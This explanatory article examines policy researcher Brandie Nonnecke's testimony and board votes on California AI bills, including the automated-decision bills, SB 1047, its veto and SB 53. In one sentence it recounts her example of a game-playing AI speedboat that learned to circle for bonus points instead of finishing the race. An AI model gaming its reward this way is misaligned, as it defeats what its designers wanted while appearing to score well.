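# Brandie Nonnecke on California's AI bills, including SB 1047

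## Who is Brandie Nonnecke, and where has she spoken about California's AI bills?

Brandie Nonnecke is a technology policy researcher. She founded the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, sat on the board of California's privacy regulator in 2025, and is now senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington. California matters in her field because many of the largest AI developers are headquartered there and Congress has passed no general AI law, which leaves much of the regulation to the states. California legislators have tried two broad kinds of AI bill. One covers software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The other covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and its best-known example is SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

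Nonnecke's fullest public statement on how California should regulate AI is her testimony to a state Assembly committee on 27 February 2024. She testified as an academic, at a hearing where the chair had ruled out discussion of particular bills. She later worked on the subject on a regulator's board and at an advocacy group, so it helps to know which post she held when she made each statement.

### The Berkeley years

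Nonnecke trained in design and journalism at Iowa State University. According to Karen Vo's profile of her for the University of California, she turned to telecommunications policy after building a website for an organisation that worked in a district of rural Uganda where few people had easy access to electricity but most owned a cell phone. She earned a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2013 and then took a research post at Berkeley. There, in 2014, she helped build the California Report Card, an online tool that let residents grade the state government. Her team built it with the office of Gavin Newsom, who was then lieutenant governor.

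In late 2018 Nonnecke became the first director of the CITRIS Policy Lab. CITRIS is a research institute that spans four University of California campuses, and the lab recruits its experts to help draft bills and brief legislators in Sacramento and Washington. The lab also kept a database of federal and California AI legislation. Nonnecke told the Assembly committee that her team recorded each bill's progress, whether it had bipartisan support and which part of AI policy it addressed. A bill's inclusion in the database does not indicate her opinion of it.

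Alongside her work at the lab, she was an associate research professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy and a co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. In 2023 she launched TecHype, a video and podcast series in which she and her guests tried to correct misunderstandings about new technologies. Her staff page at Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Brandie Nonnecke*, lists all three Berkeley posts as former ones, and Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke* describes TecHype in the past tense.

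At the hearing, Nonnecke called the governor's 2023 executive order on generative AI "a little bit short sighted", remarking that she knew she was on record. Her lab had spent two years helping the California Department of Technology and the state's procurement staff prepare to buy AI responsibly. Her team had also written a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which she recommended to the committee. Neither gave her an obvious financial stake in any bill, but they suggest that she came to the hearing already persuaded that documented risk reviews are worth doing.

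### The hearing of 27 February 2024

The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee met that afternoon for an informational hearing, where members question experts but don't vote. Its staff had written a background paper, *Understanding AI* (2024), which covers AI's development from early computers to large language models and then its known harms, beginning with bias in hiring tools. The paper describes AI as "math, not magic". Both the paper and the hearing were meant to teach.

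The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), begins with the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, telling the room, "We will not be discussing any specific bills". She said members had introduced more than 30 AI bills in the Assembly alone that year, and she wanted the committee to shape them into a single framework. One of her own bills on automated decisions had been in print for twelve days, and SB 1047 had been before the Senate for twenty. Because of the chair's rule, Nonnecke's silence about both bills is not evidence of approval or disapproval.

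She was the only witness on the first panel. Specialists on how to define AI in law followed her, and officials from the European Commission were in the room waiting to speak. Most of her slides were a primer on AI. She explained the main types of machine learning by asking how a program might tell apples from tomatoes, and she showed a racing game in which an AI-controlled speedboat had learned to circle for bonus points instead of finishing the race. She turned to policy only at the end, when she warned about the companies that were starting to sell audits of AI systems.

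Nonnecke gave the rest of her policy advice in answer to members' questions. Buffy Wicks, who represents part of the San Francisco Bay Area, asked what kind of regulatory framework Nonnecke would recommend, and later whether the industry was regulating itself well. Bauer-Kahan asked what audits and risk assessments involve in practice, and about some advocates' demand that the state ban AI more advanced than today's. Nonnecke's reply to that last question, which touched on computing power, is the part of her testimony most relevant to SB 1047.

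She gave that reply on the spot, in a few sentences, so it is good evidence of her instinct on the question but weaker evidence of a worked-out position. By contrast, she had planned to give the warning about auditors. The transcript is also rough, with CITRIS written as "Citrus" and some sentences garbled, so the general sense of a passage is more reliable than its exact wording.

### One vote of five

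A year later Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, appointed Nonnecke to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency. CITRIS posted a notice, *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, on 4 February 2025. In it, she said she looked forward to working on "complex privacy issues arising from emerging technologies".

California voters created the agency in November 2020 by passing Proposition 24, a ballot measure on privacy. Its board has five members. The governor picks the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker pick one each, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The board writes regulations under an existing privacy law but doesn't vote on bills. It takes public comments on draft regulations and sends the final text to the state's Office of Administrative Law for approval.

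During Nonnecke's time on the board, it was finishing rules on automated decision-making technology. These rules partly overlap with the Legislature's bills on automated decisions, and the main dispute was over how much software they should cover. An early draft definition, quoted by Chehade and Kim, covered any system that uses computation to "facilitate human decision-making", which is broad enough to include much ordinary office software. By the spring of 2025 the agency had received 630 submissions on its proposals. At a meeting on 4 April the board told its staff to scale back the rules and narrow the definition, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

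Nonnecke deserves neither credit nor blame for that decision. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the April meeting (2025), the moderator calls her name, hears no answer and counts four members present. She did attend on 24 July, when, as the National Law Review reported, the board advanced the finished rules for state approval.

A board member also speaks under constraints that a professor does not have. California's open-meetings law limits discussion to the items on the agenda, as the chair reminded everyone at the start of the July session. And the agency takes its own positions. In the July transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), executive director Tom Kemp tells the board that the agency was among the first government bodies to oppose a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and that it was backing several privacy bills in Sacramento.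 Nonnecke's seat on the board does not make these positions her own statements.

Nonnecke no longer serves on the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy. The agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2025) for 7 November still lists her as a member. CalPrivacy says that Rivas appointed Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, in December 2025, and it announced the appointment on 12 January 2026. Smalley reported in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* that Ozer replaced Nonnecke, but gave no reason for the change.

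### The move to an advocacy group

Nonnecke had already changed jobs by then. On 20 June 2025, she signed *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025) as ARI's senior policy director. The analysis compared the number of AI laws in each state with public interest in chatbots. She therefore held the ARI post and the board seat together for at least four and a half months.

In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes itself as a bipartisan nonprofit that advocates for policy in the public interest. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. State law is one of its main concerns. As Rocco wrote in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*, ARI is hiring a dozen people to press for AI policy in all 50 states,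 and it has worked to defeat federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

When Nonnecke writes for ARI that state AI laws do no harm, or may even help, she reaches a conclusion that her employer's campaign depends on. The conclusion may still be right, but the paper's method deserves closer scrutiny than if she had published it from Berkeley. Her 2024 testimony predates both the board seat and the ARI job, so it is the better guide to her own views.

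### How a bill becomes law in California

A bill starts in either the 80-member Assembly or the 40-member Senate, and is labeled AB for Assembly Bill or SB for Senate Bill. A policy committee first hears witnesses on the bill's text and can amend it or vote it down. If the bill would cost the state more than a small sum, it must also pass the house's Appropriations Committee, which rules on hundreds of such bills in one sitting and holds many back with little explanation. Bills that pass committee go to the full house, where most need a simple majority, and then repeat these steps in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes.

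The governor then has 12 days to sign or veto the bill, or about a month if it arrives at the end of a session. If he does nothing, it becomes law. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Legislature had not done that for more than four decades, so in practice a veto is final. After a veto, the author usually comes back with a new bill under a new number, often a milder one.

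### The bills and their vocabulary

California enacted 24 AI laws in 2024 and 2025, according to FREOPP, a free-market think tank. Only a few bills are relevant to Nonnecke's views.

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, for instance in hiring, lending or public benefits. Some bills use the term "automated decision tool", and the privacy agency uses "automated decision-making technology" for much the same thing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so California's bills identify these models mainly by a compute threshold, meaning that duties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations.

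Risk-based regulation instead sorts systems by how dangerous their use is, regardless of the technique behind them. Under such a law, a tool that screens job applicants would face strict rules even if it ran on simple statistics, while a far more advanced program that suggests films might face almost none. Either kind of law can require a risk assessment, a documented review of the harms a system could cause and the steps taken to reduce them. It can also require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the system or its developer, often at the developer's expense.

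The bills on automated decisions are these:

- AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan, January 2023) would have made developers and users of automated decision tools assess them for discrimination; it stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee that May.
- AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan, February 2024) revived the idea and passed the Assembly, then died in August 2024 without a final Senate vote.
- SB 7 (Jerry McNerney, December 2024) would have limited how employers use ADS to discipline and dismiss workers; Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.
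- AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, February 2025) would require performance checks on ADS and give people a way to appeal important decisions; it passed the Assembly in June 2025 and stalled in the Senate that September.

Two bills deal with frontier models, both by Senator Scott Wiener:

- SB 1047 (February 2024) would have put safety duties and yearly third-party audits on developers of models above a compute threshold and a cost threshold; both houses passed it in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.
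- SB 53 (January 2025) makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and makes frontier developers report serious incidents to the state; Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

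## What does she think an AI law should regulate?

In her 2024 testimony, Nonnecke advised California to regulate uses of AI that can seriously harm people, regardless of the technique involved, and to require companies to look for those harms before selling a product. She also warned that the outside firms that check these products need oversight too.

### Regulate the use, before the sale

Wicks asked how legislators should regulate a technology that changes much faster than they can pass laws. Nonnecke pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then weeks from formal adoption. In the CalMatters transcript, she praises its risk-based approach as "agnostic to the type of AI" and therefore able to keep up as the technology changes. She advised against any law aimed at one type of AI.

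Gerard de Graaf, the EU envoy who spoke on the next panel, said the act is a product-safety law, much like the rules for dishwashers and lawnmowers. He estimated that in practice it regulates only 10 to 15 percent of AI, in areas such as health care, welfare benefits and policing.

Nonnecke mentioned that the European act she used as a model has "some additional safeguards for certain types of AI", so it doesn't fully match the advice she drew from it. She didn't say when a type of AI might deserve its own rules.

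She also liked the act's timing. American law lets a job applicant sue over a discriminatory hiring tool, but by the time anyone sues, she said, "the harm has already happened". The EU makes companies reduce the risk before the product goes on the market. Her argument is stronger than she made it sound, because people who don't know that software helped to reject them have little reason to sue. Bauer-Kahan complained of this secrecy in her statement for *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of one of her bills.

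### The older systems

When Bauer-Kahan asked which AI issues legislators should focus on, Nonnecke answered, "Honestly, not chasing the hype". By hype she meant generative AI, which produces text and images. She accepted that it carries risks but said Californians would get hurt if the state regulated only that. Simpler systems had been making decisions about people for decades, often without their knowledge. Many of these systems are little more than regression, a standard statistical method.

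Her own examples of everyday AI were social media feeds and the placing of bus stops. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes a tool that better shows why this matters, and that a law on generative AI would not have covered. Developers built it in 2007 to help doctors judge whether a patient who had delivered by cesarean section could safely give birth vaginally the next time. A 2017 study found that it rated Black and Latino patients as less likely to succeed than white patients, and doctors performed more cesareans on them as a result.

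Nonnecke called generative AI "incredibly hyped" in early 2024. Her argument doesn't depend on that description, because a faulty risk score can still lead a lender to deny someone a loan, however capable the newest models become.

### Which bias, and how to find it

Josh Hoover, a Republican member, asked how to deal with bias in AI. Nonnecke replied that AI doesn't create bias but reproduces what is already in society, and leaves evidence that people can measure and act on. The first half of that is too strong. She went on to cite three kinds of bias identified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and one of them can come from the system itself:

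- Human bias is the prejudice, often unconscious, of the people who label the data or act on the results.
- Institutional bias comes from the habits of organisations, such as a long history of hiring mostly men.
- Statistical bias is a systematic error in the data or the model, for example when the data leave out part of the population.

She said no system can be free of all three biases at once, so the people responsible have to decide which one matters most in a given use and manage that one. For a hiring tool, her test was whether it screens out women at a higher rate than men. According to the AB 2930 analysis, Amazon abandoned a hiring system in 2015 after finding that it was excluding women. The company had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

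Nonnecke only sketched the audit, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women to a recruiter. The auditor first compares the two rates, 30 percent and 18 percent. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what caused it.

The next step could use the counterfactual method she mentioned earlier in her testimony, which means changing one detail of an application and running it again to see whether the result changes. If replacing "women's chess club" with "chess club" raises the score, the tool is penalising a sign of the applicant's sex. If such changes make no difference, the gap may come from a requirement that fewer women meet, such as an unbroken work history, and the employer has to ask whether the job needs it.

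Fixing one bias can leave another in place, because there is more than one way to measure fairness. An employer might equalize the two pass rates and still find that the tool wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Nonnecke therefore wanted the measure of fairness chosen for each use. She also called for continuous monitoring, which here would mean repeating the comparison as new applicants arrive, since a tool that is fair to one set of applicants may not be fair to the next.

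Nonnecke didn't address the difficulty that comparing men with women requires someone to record each applicant's gender. Alastair Mactaggart, who helped write Proposition 24 and later sat with her on the privacy agency's board, raised this at the meeting of 1 May 2025. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), he objected that a duty to ensure that software doesn't discriminate would push companies to collect their workers' race, gender and sexual orientation, an odd result for a privacy regulator. Another member, Jeffrey Worthe, answered that a ride-hailing firm that simply sends the closest car doesn't need to know anyone's race.

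Worthe was right about deliberate discrimination, but a neutral rule can still produce unequal results, and without the data nobody would notice. When legislators asked about the state's use of generative AI, Nonnecke had told them to collect only the data a task needs, which may be a lot for a bias audit.

### Who checks the auditors?

When Wicks asked whether the industry was regulating itself effectively, Nonnecke said, "No, no. I would say no." She explained that companies have an incentive to assess risks in ways that let them keep operating. A company can also use an assessment to avoid scrutiny by listing the risks it found and fixed, because outsiders can't tell which risks it never looked for.

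She saw some progress. Companies had begun to apply NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and publish the results, which lets others compare their methods. She expected experts to agree on AI audits as they had in cybersecurity, but thought it was too early for a settled method. In the meantime, she cautioned against "having industry decide what a risk assessment looks like".

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nonnecke had noticed that more auditors and certifiers were offering to confirm that a company's model complies with the law. The company pays them, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. She feared that some companies would in effect buy a certificate, leaving the public with a false sense of security. She proposed overseeing the auditors, perhaps by licensing them, but didn't say who should set the standard or what an auditor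 would have to know.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, became law in California on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit the law covers without registering. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors may not take on a client if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

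This answers part of Nonnecke's warning. Legislators may have got the idea elsewhere, however: the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) links the bill to a federal report of March 2024 that recommended certifying auditors. The law also falls short of what she described in some ways:

- Auditors have to register and supply information about themselves, but the official summary mentions no test of competence, which a licence would normally involve.
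- The 2025 version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months before or after an audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit.
- The 2025 version told auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", which gives industry much of the say over what a good audit is.

Newsom signed a companion bill, Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the same day. CIO Dive reported that it sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The version before the Legislature in July 2025 would also have given companies with a certificate some protection from lawsuits over harm their AI caused. Nonnecke's fear that companies could buy certificates applies most strongly to that version, because a careless certifier could have weakened a victim's case in court as well as misled the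 public.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed AB 1405 in 2025 on grounds close to Nonnecke's, arguing that AI auditing lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. But it concluded that the state should hold off on requiring outside audits of private companies and rely on tools such as impact assessments. Companies can usually write those themselves, so the proposal would leave the problem she had described in place. Her position is more consistent, though it means asking companies to pay for audits before anyone has agreed on how to do them well.

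### How the bills on automated decisions compare

Nonnecke spoke in general terms, and three of the four bills below came later. Comparing them with her advice doesn't show that she supported any of them.

| Bill | Main duties | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 (April 2024 version) | Yearly impact assessments by developers and users; notice to the people affected; another way to decide, where feasible; a ban on discriminatory tools | Died in the Senate, August 2024 |
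| AB 1018 (April 2025 version) | Tests of accuracy and bias before first use and at least yearly; outside audits; notice, opt-out, correction and appeal | Passed the Assembly, June 2025; stalled in the Senate that September |
| SB 7 | Limits on employers' use of ADS to discipline and dismiss workers | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act | A ban on relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers | Signed, 30 September 2026 |

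AB 1018 comes closest to her advice. It covers any automated decision system designed or used for important decisions, and lists 14 areas of life in which decisions count as important, from jobs and housing to bail and internet access. Developers would have to test new systems before anyone used them and hire an independent auditor to check the testing. An organisation whose system affected at least 6,000 people in three years would also need an outside audit. The Assembly's staff called the audits "a substantial but controversial provision", but the developer would choose and pay its auditor, and could black out trade secrets in the documents it handed over.

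Under AB 2930, developers and users would have assessed their own tools without an outside auditor, and the state's Civil Rights Department could have demanded the results. Microsoft and the personnel-software company Workday supported the bill. It covered only tools "specifically developed and marketed" for important decisions, so it might not have applied to an employer who used a general chatbot to rank applicants. A law that followed Nonnecke's advice would cover that employer, because the use would be just as risky.

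SB 947 also regulates a use, but protects people differently. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes it as ensuring that "real people review automated employment actions". Nonnecke proposed finding the fault in the software before a company sells it, and didn't ask for a human to approve each decision. A manager who reviews a dismissal can catch an obvious mistake, but is unlikely to notice that the software flags one group of workers more often than another, which an audit could detect.

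The No Robo Bosses Act came out of a campaign by organised labour. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) reported that Newsom signed seven of nine AI bills that unions wanted, after they warned that his decisions would affect their support for a presidential run. In *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, Maxwell (2026) called the act the country's first ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

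AB 2930 and AB 1018 would both have covered public agencies. Nonnecke's old institute, CITRIS, announced in an undated notice, *AI that’s fair, reliable, safe*, that it had co-hosted a briefing at the State Capitol to support accountability in government use of AI. The notice doesn't name her, so it is evidence of the institute's position, not hers.

### Her votes at the privacy agency

As a board member, Nonnecke had to vote on rules, and she accepted weaker ones than her testimony might suggest. Staff brought a much narrower draft of the rules on automated decisions to the meeting of 1 May 2025. It no longer covered online advertising based on people's behaviour or used the term "artificial intelligence". Jennifer Urban, the chair, said it favoured businesses even more than the board had requested in April. Staff estimated that first-year costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million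 and that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*.

At the meeting, Nonnecke repeated her warning about self-assessment. She said that if the agency let industry define a risk assessment, companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded". The board then unanimously approved the narrower draft.

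Newsom and business groups had both pressed the California Privacy Protection Agency to cut back its rules. But agency staff traced about 430 public comments to a letter-writing campaign in favour of the draft rules, and about 165 to industry groups.

The final vote came on 24 July. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that Nonnecke objected to giving businesses three years to submit audits, which seemed to her "like a pretty long time". She still voted for the package. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) recorded the result as 5-0 and called the rules "significantly watered down".

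The biggest change was to the definition of the technology covered. According to Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025), the rules on automated decisions now apply only to technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement. A company could try to avoid them by having a recruiter approve the software's list of rejected applicants. The new definition fits badly with Nonnecke's concern about systems that quietly influence decisions, and her hiring example could fall outside the rules.

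Her vote doesn't prove that she had changed her mind. The agency's lawyer had told the board in May that if it didn't submit the rules by November, it would have to restart a process that had already taken years. A member who found the rules too weak could still have preferred them to none. The rules also kept risk assessments, which she had recommended in 2024. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, and the first risk assessments are due at the end of that year, according to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

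### Breadth and cost

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against AB 1018 that objected to the bill's breadth, workability and cost. Mactaggart raised a similar concern about breadth when the privacy board discussed its own draft. He feared that a company would have to write a risk assessment because its employees used key cards to enter the building, or because a driver delivered pizza to nurses at a hospital. Neelofer Shaikh, an agency lawyer, doubted that the pizza delivery would count, since the rule concerned software that evaluates a person, but she offered to tighten the wording.

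Nonnecke's approach answers this objection in principle, because a law based on risk should not cover key cards or pizza deliveries. But somebody still has to list the risky uses, and most of the argument is over that list. Nonnecke offered no list in 2024, nor any exemption for small firms. AB 2930 exempted organisations with fewer than 25 employees whose tools affected fewer than 1,000 people.

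Mactaggart also asked how a small business could verify off-the-shelf software from a company like Microsoft. Checks before sale help because they put the first duty on the developer, who knows the product best. But they aren't enough, because a tool that works well for one employer may work badly for another. That is why AB 1018 also gave duties to the organisations that use these systems.

She said less about cost and gave no figures. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the privacy agency expected its final rules to cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $10 billion, and to bring $282 billion in benefits. Most of those benefits come from a projected fall in crime due to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments in the same package, so the estimate doesn't show whether checking a hiring tool for bias is worth the money.

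## What do her views imply about SB 1047, its veto and SB 53?

Nonnecke's advice to regulate risky uses of AI is easy to apply to a law on hiring software. It is harder to apply to SB 1047 and SB 53, because both bills cover models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of how people use them. In her 2024 testimony, she argued briefly against using computing power in this way, but she was discussing a White House order. She has made no known statement for or against SB 1047, its veto or SB 53.

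### What she has said about the bills

The nearest thing to a position on SB 1047 is a pair of short explainers from TecHype, the series she hosted. The CITRIS Policy Lab's *TecHype* page lists one on what was at stake with the bill and another on whether Newsom would sign the amended version. In the notes to the first, *The Battle Over AI Safety*, the producers ask whether society is ready for the risks of these AI models or should "let innovation take its course and deal with the consequences later". The second option sounds careless, but the notes only advertise a ten-minute episode and don't state a policy position.

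There isn't even an explainer on SB 53. Jessica Newman, who works on AI risk at another Berkeley centre, praised the bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Newman was speaking for herself, so her support is not evidence of Nonnecke's view.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) explained that it also covered versions of those models that another company had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning, or training further.

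Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer directly controlled. It therefore didn't extend to copies that other people had downloaded.

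According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, after release the developer would have had to review its protocol every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Yearly audits by an outside firm would have started in 2026.

Wiener softened the bill in August 2024. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that he dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Roughly, a developer would have to act as a careful company would, instead of giving assurance that its model was safe. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* adds that civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30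 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, the fines would be $10 million and then $30 million.

The amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante.

### Her argument about computing power

At the 2024 hearing, Bauer-Kahan doubted that the state could ban AI more advanced than today's. Nonnecke agreed, calling a ban "completely infeasible" because "the companies are going to move forward".

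That reason is weak because it shows only that companies won't stop voluntarily, not that a law couldn't stop them. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, criticises AI chief executives for talking like bystanders to a danger that someone else should prevent. Nonnecke was far more willing than those executives to have the state step in, but on this question she too took the companies' progress as given. In any case, SB 1047 would have let developers train models of any size if they met its safety duties.

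She then brought up, unprompted, President Biden's since-rescinded executive order on AI, which used computing power "as a proxy for risk" and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In the CalMatters transcript, Nonnecke objected that companies would train just below the threshold and that the field was moving towards models that get better results from less computing power and less data. She again recommended regulating by area of use.

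SB 1047, which was before the Senate by then, used the same measure, so Nonnecke's objections to the order apply equally to the bill. But the chair's rule kept her from discussing the bill, and she might have thought its other provisions made up for the flaw.

When Bauer-Kahan remarked that this approach resembled the EU's AI Act, Nonnecke agreed. But the act also has a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the White House figure. The law she held up as an example thus supplements its rules on risky uses with the device she had just criticised. Her testimony is therefore stronger evidence against relying on computing power alone than against using it at all.

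### How Newsom's reasons compare

Seven months later Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as writing that the bill did not take into account whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" and put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also shared Nonnecke's doubt that size is a good guide to danger. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Nonnecke had used the same phrase at the hearing, though about companies that buy certificates from lenient auditors.

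Newsom and Nonnecke also agreed on prevention. His statement that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", which staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted, resembles her argument for checking products before sale.

Newsom and Nonnecke differed over what should come next. Newsom wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, or evidence about where its capabilities are heading. Nonnecke's concern with older, simpler systems doesn't depend on such a forecast. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom also rejected SB 7, which would have regulated the kind of high-risk use he had said SB 1047 failed to address. Nothing suggests he took his argument from Nonnecke, and other critics of SB 1047 had been saying much the same for months.

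The argument about "basic functions" is also weaker than it looks. As Nonnecke explained to the committee, a foundation model is one on which people can build many different applications. Its developer can't know them all when training ends. SB 1047 would have dealt with this by requiring one check of the model, at its developer, and a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had no obligations to the state. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi pointed out that even developers' duties were mostly to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

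### The report she reviewed

After the veto, Newsom asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's findings in June 2025. Nonnecke isn't an author, but she is one of 24 people thanked for reviewing the March draft. The acknowledgements don't describe her comments. The group took no position on any bill, so her review doesn't show that she supported SB 53.

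Bommasani and colleagues reached a conclusion close to hers on computing power. They advise against using it alone as a threshold, partly because it doesn't account for how people distribute and use a model. They also found that her forecast about efficiency had come true. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong model called R1, and a given level of performance required less computing power than before. Developers were also improving results by letting models compute for longer when answering a question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

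But they didn't discard the measure, because the alternatives have problems of their own:

- The size of the company is easy to check, but a small firm can build a very influential model, while a large one may only be trying AI out.
- Tests of what a model can do come closest to the danger itself, but experts don't agree on which tests to trust, and nobody can run them until the model exists.
- The number of users, or the kind of use, shows a model's effect on society, but only after release.

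A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, and outsiders who run the data centre may be able to verify it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that, if lawmakers use computing power at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They also want the state to be able to change both the threshold and the measure as the technology changes.

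Nonnecke's preferred test belongs with the third item on that list. It is a good way to decide who must check a hiring tool, but it can't be used to decide what a developer should do before training a model, because nobody has used the model yet.

### What SB 53 kept

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies much more on disclosure than SB 1047. A company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025) summarises these as incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law also protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's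 SB 53* notes.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | All covered developers | Large developers only |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
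| Fines | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |

The revenue test exempts start-ups from the heaviest paperwork. It also lets a company with little income and a very powerful model avoid publishing a framework, a gap Bommasani and colleagues had warned about when discussing DeepSeek.

Nonnecke's general views give her another reason to criticise SB 53, besides its reliance on computing power. Each large developer writes its own framework, and no outside auditor checks it. This is the kind of self-assessment she had warned about. SB 1047 at least required an audit, though she would have wanted to know who oversaw the auditor.

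### A model just under the line

A hypothetical example illustrates her point about evasion. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), then by six. If a company plans a model with 1 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26, so the law applies. If the company cuts the text to 16.5 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^25 and the law no longer applies.

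The smaller run would use about 8 percent less text, and the model would be almost as capable. The company could probably make up the difference by letting the model compute for longer when it answers. The company couldn't avoid SB 53 by splitting the training in two, because the law counts the computing used in later fine-tuning towards the total.

Nonnecke was right, then, that a company could do this, but a leading one might not want to. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that stayed just under the threshold for two years would end up with about a sixteenth of its rivals' computing power, in order to avoid a law that mostly requires it to publish documents and report accidents.

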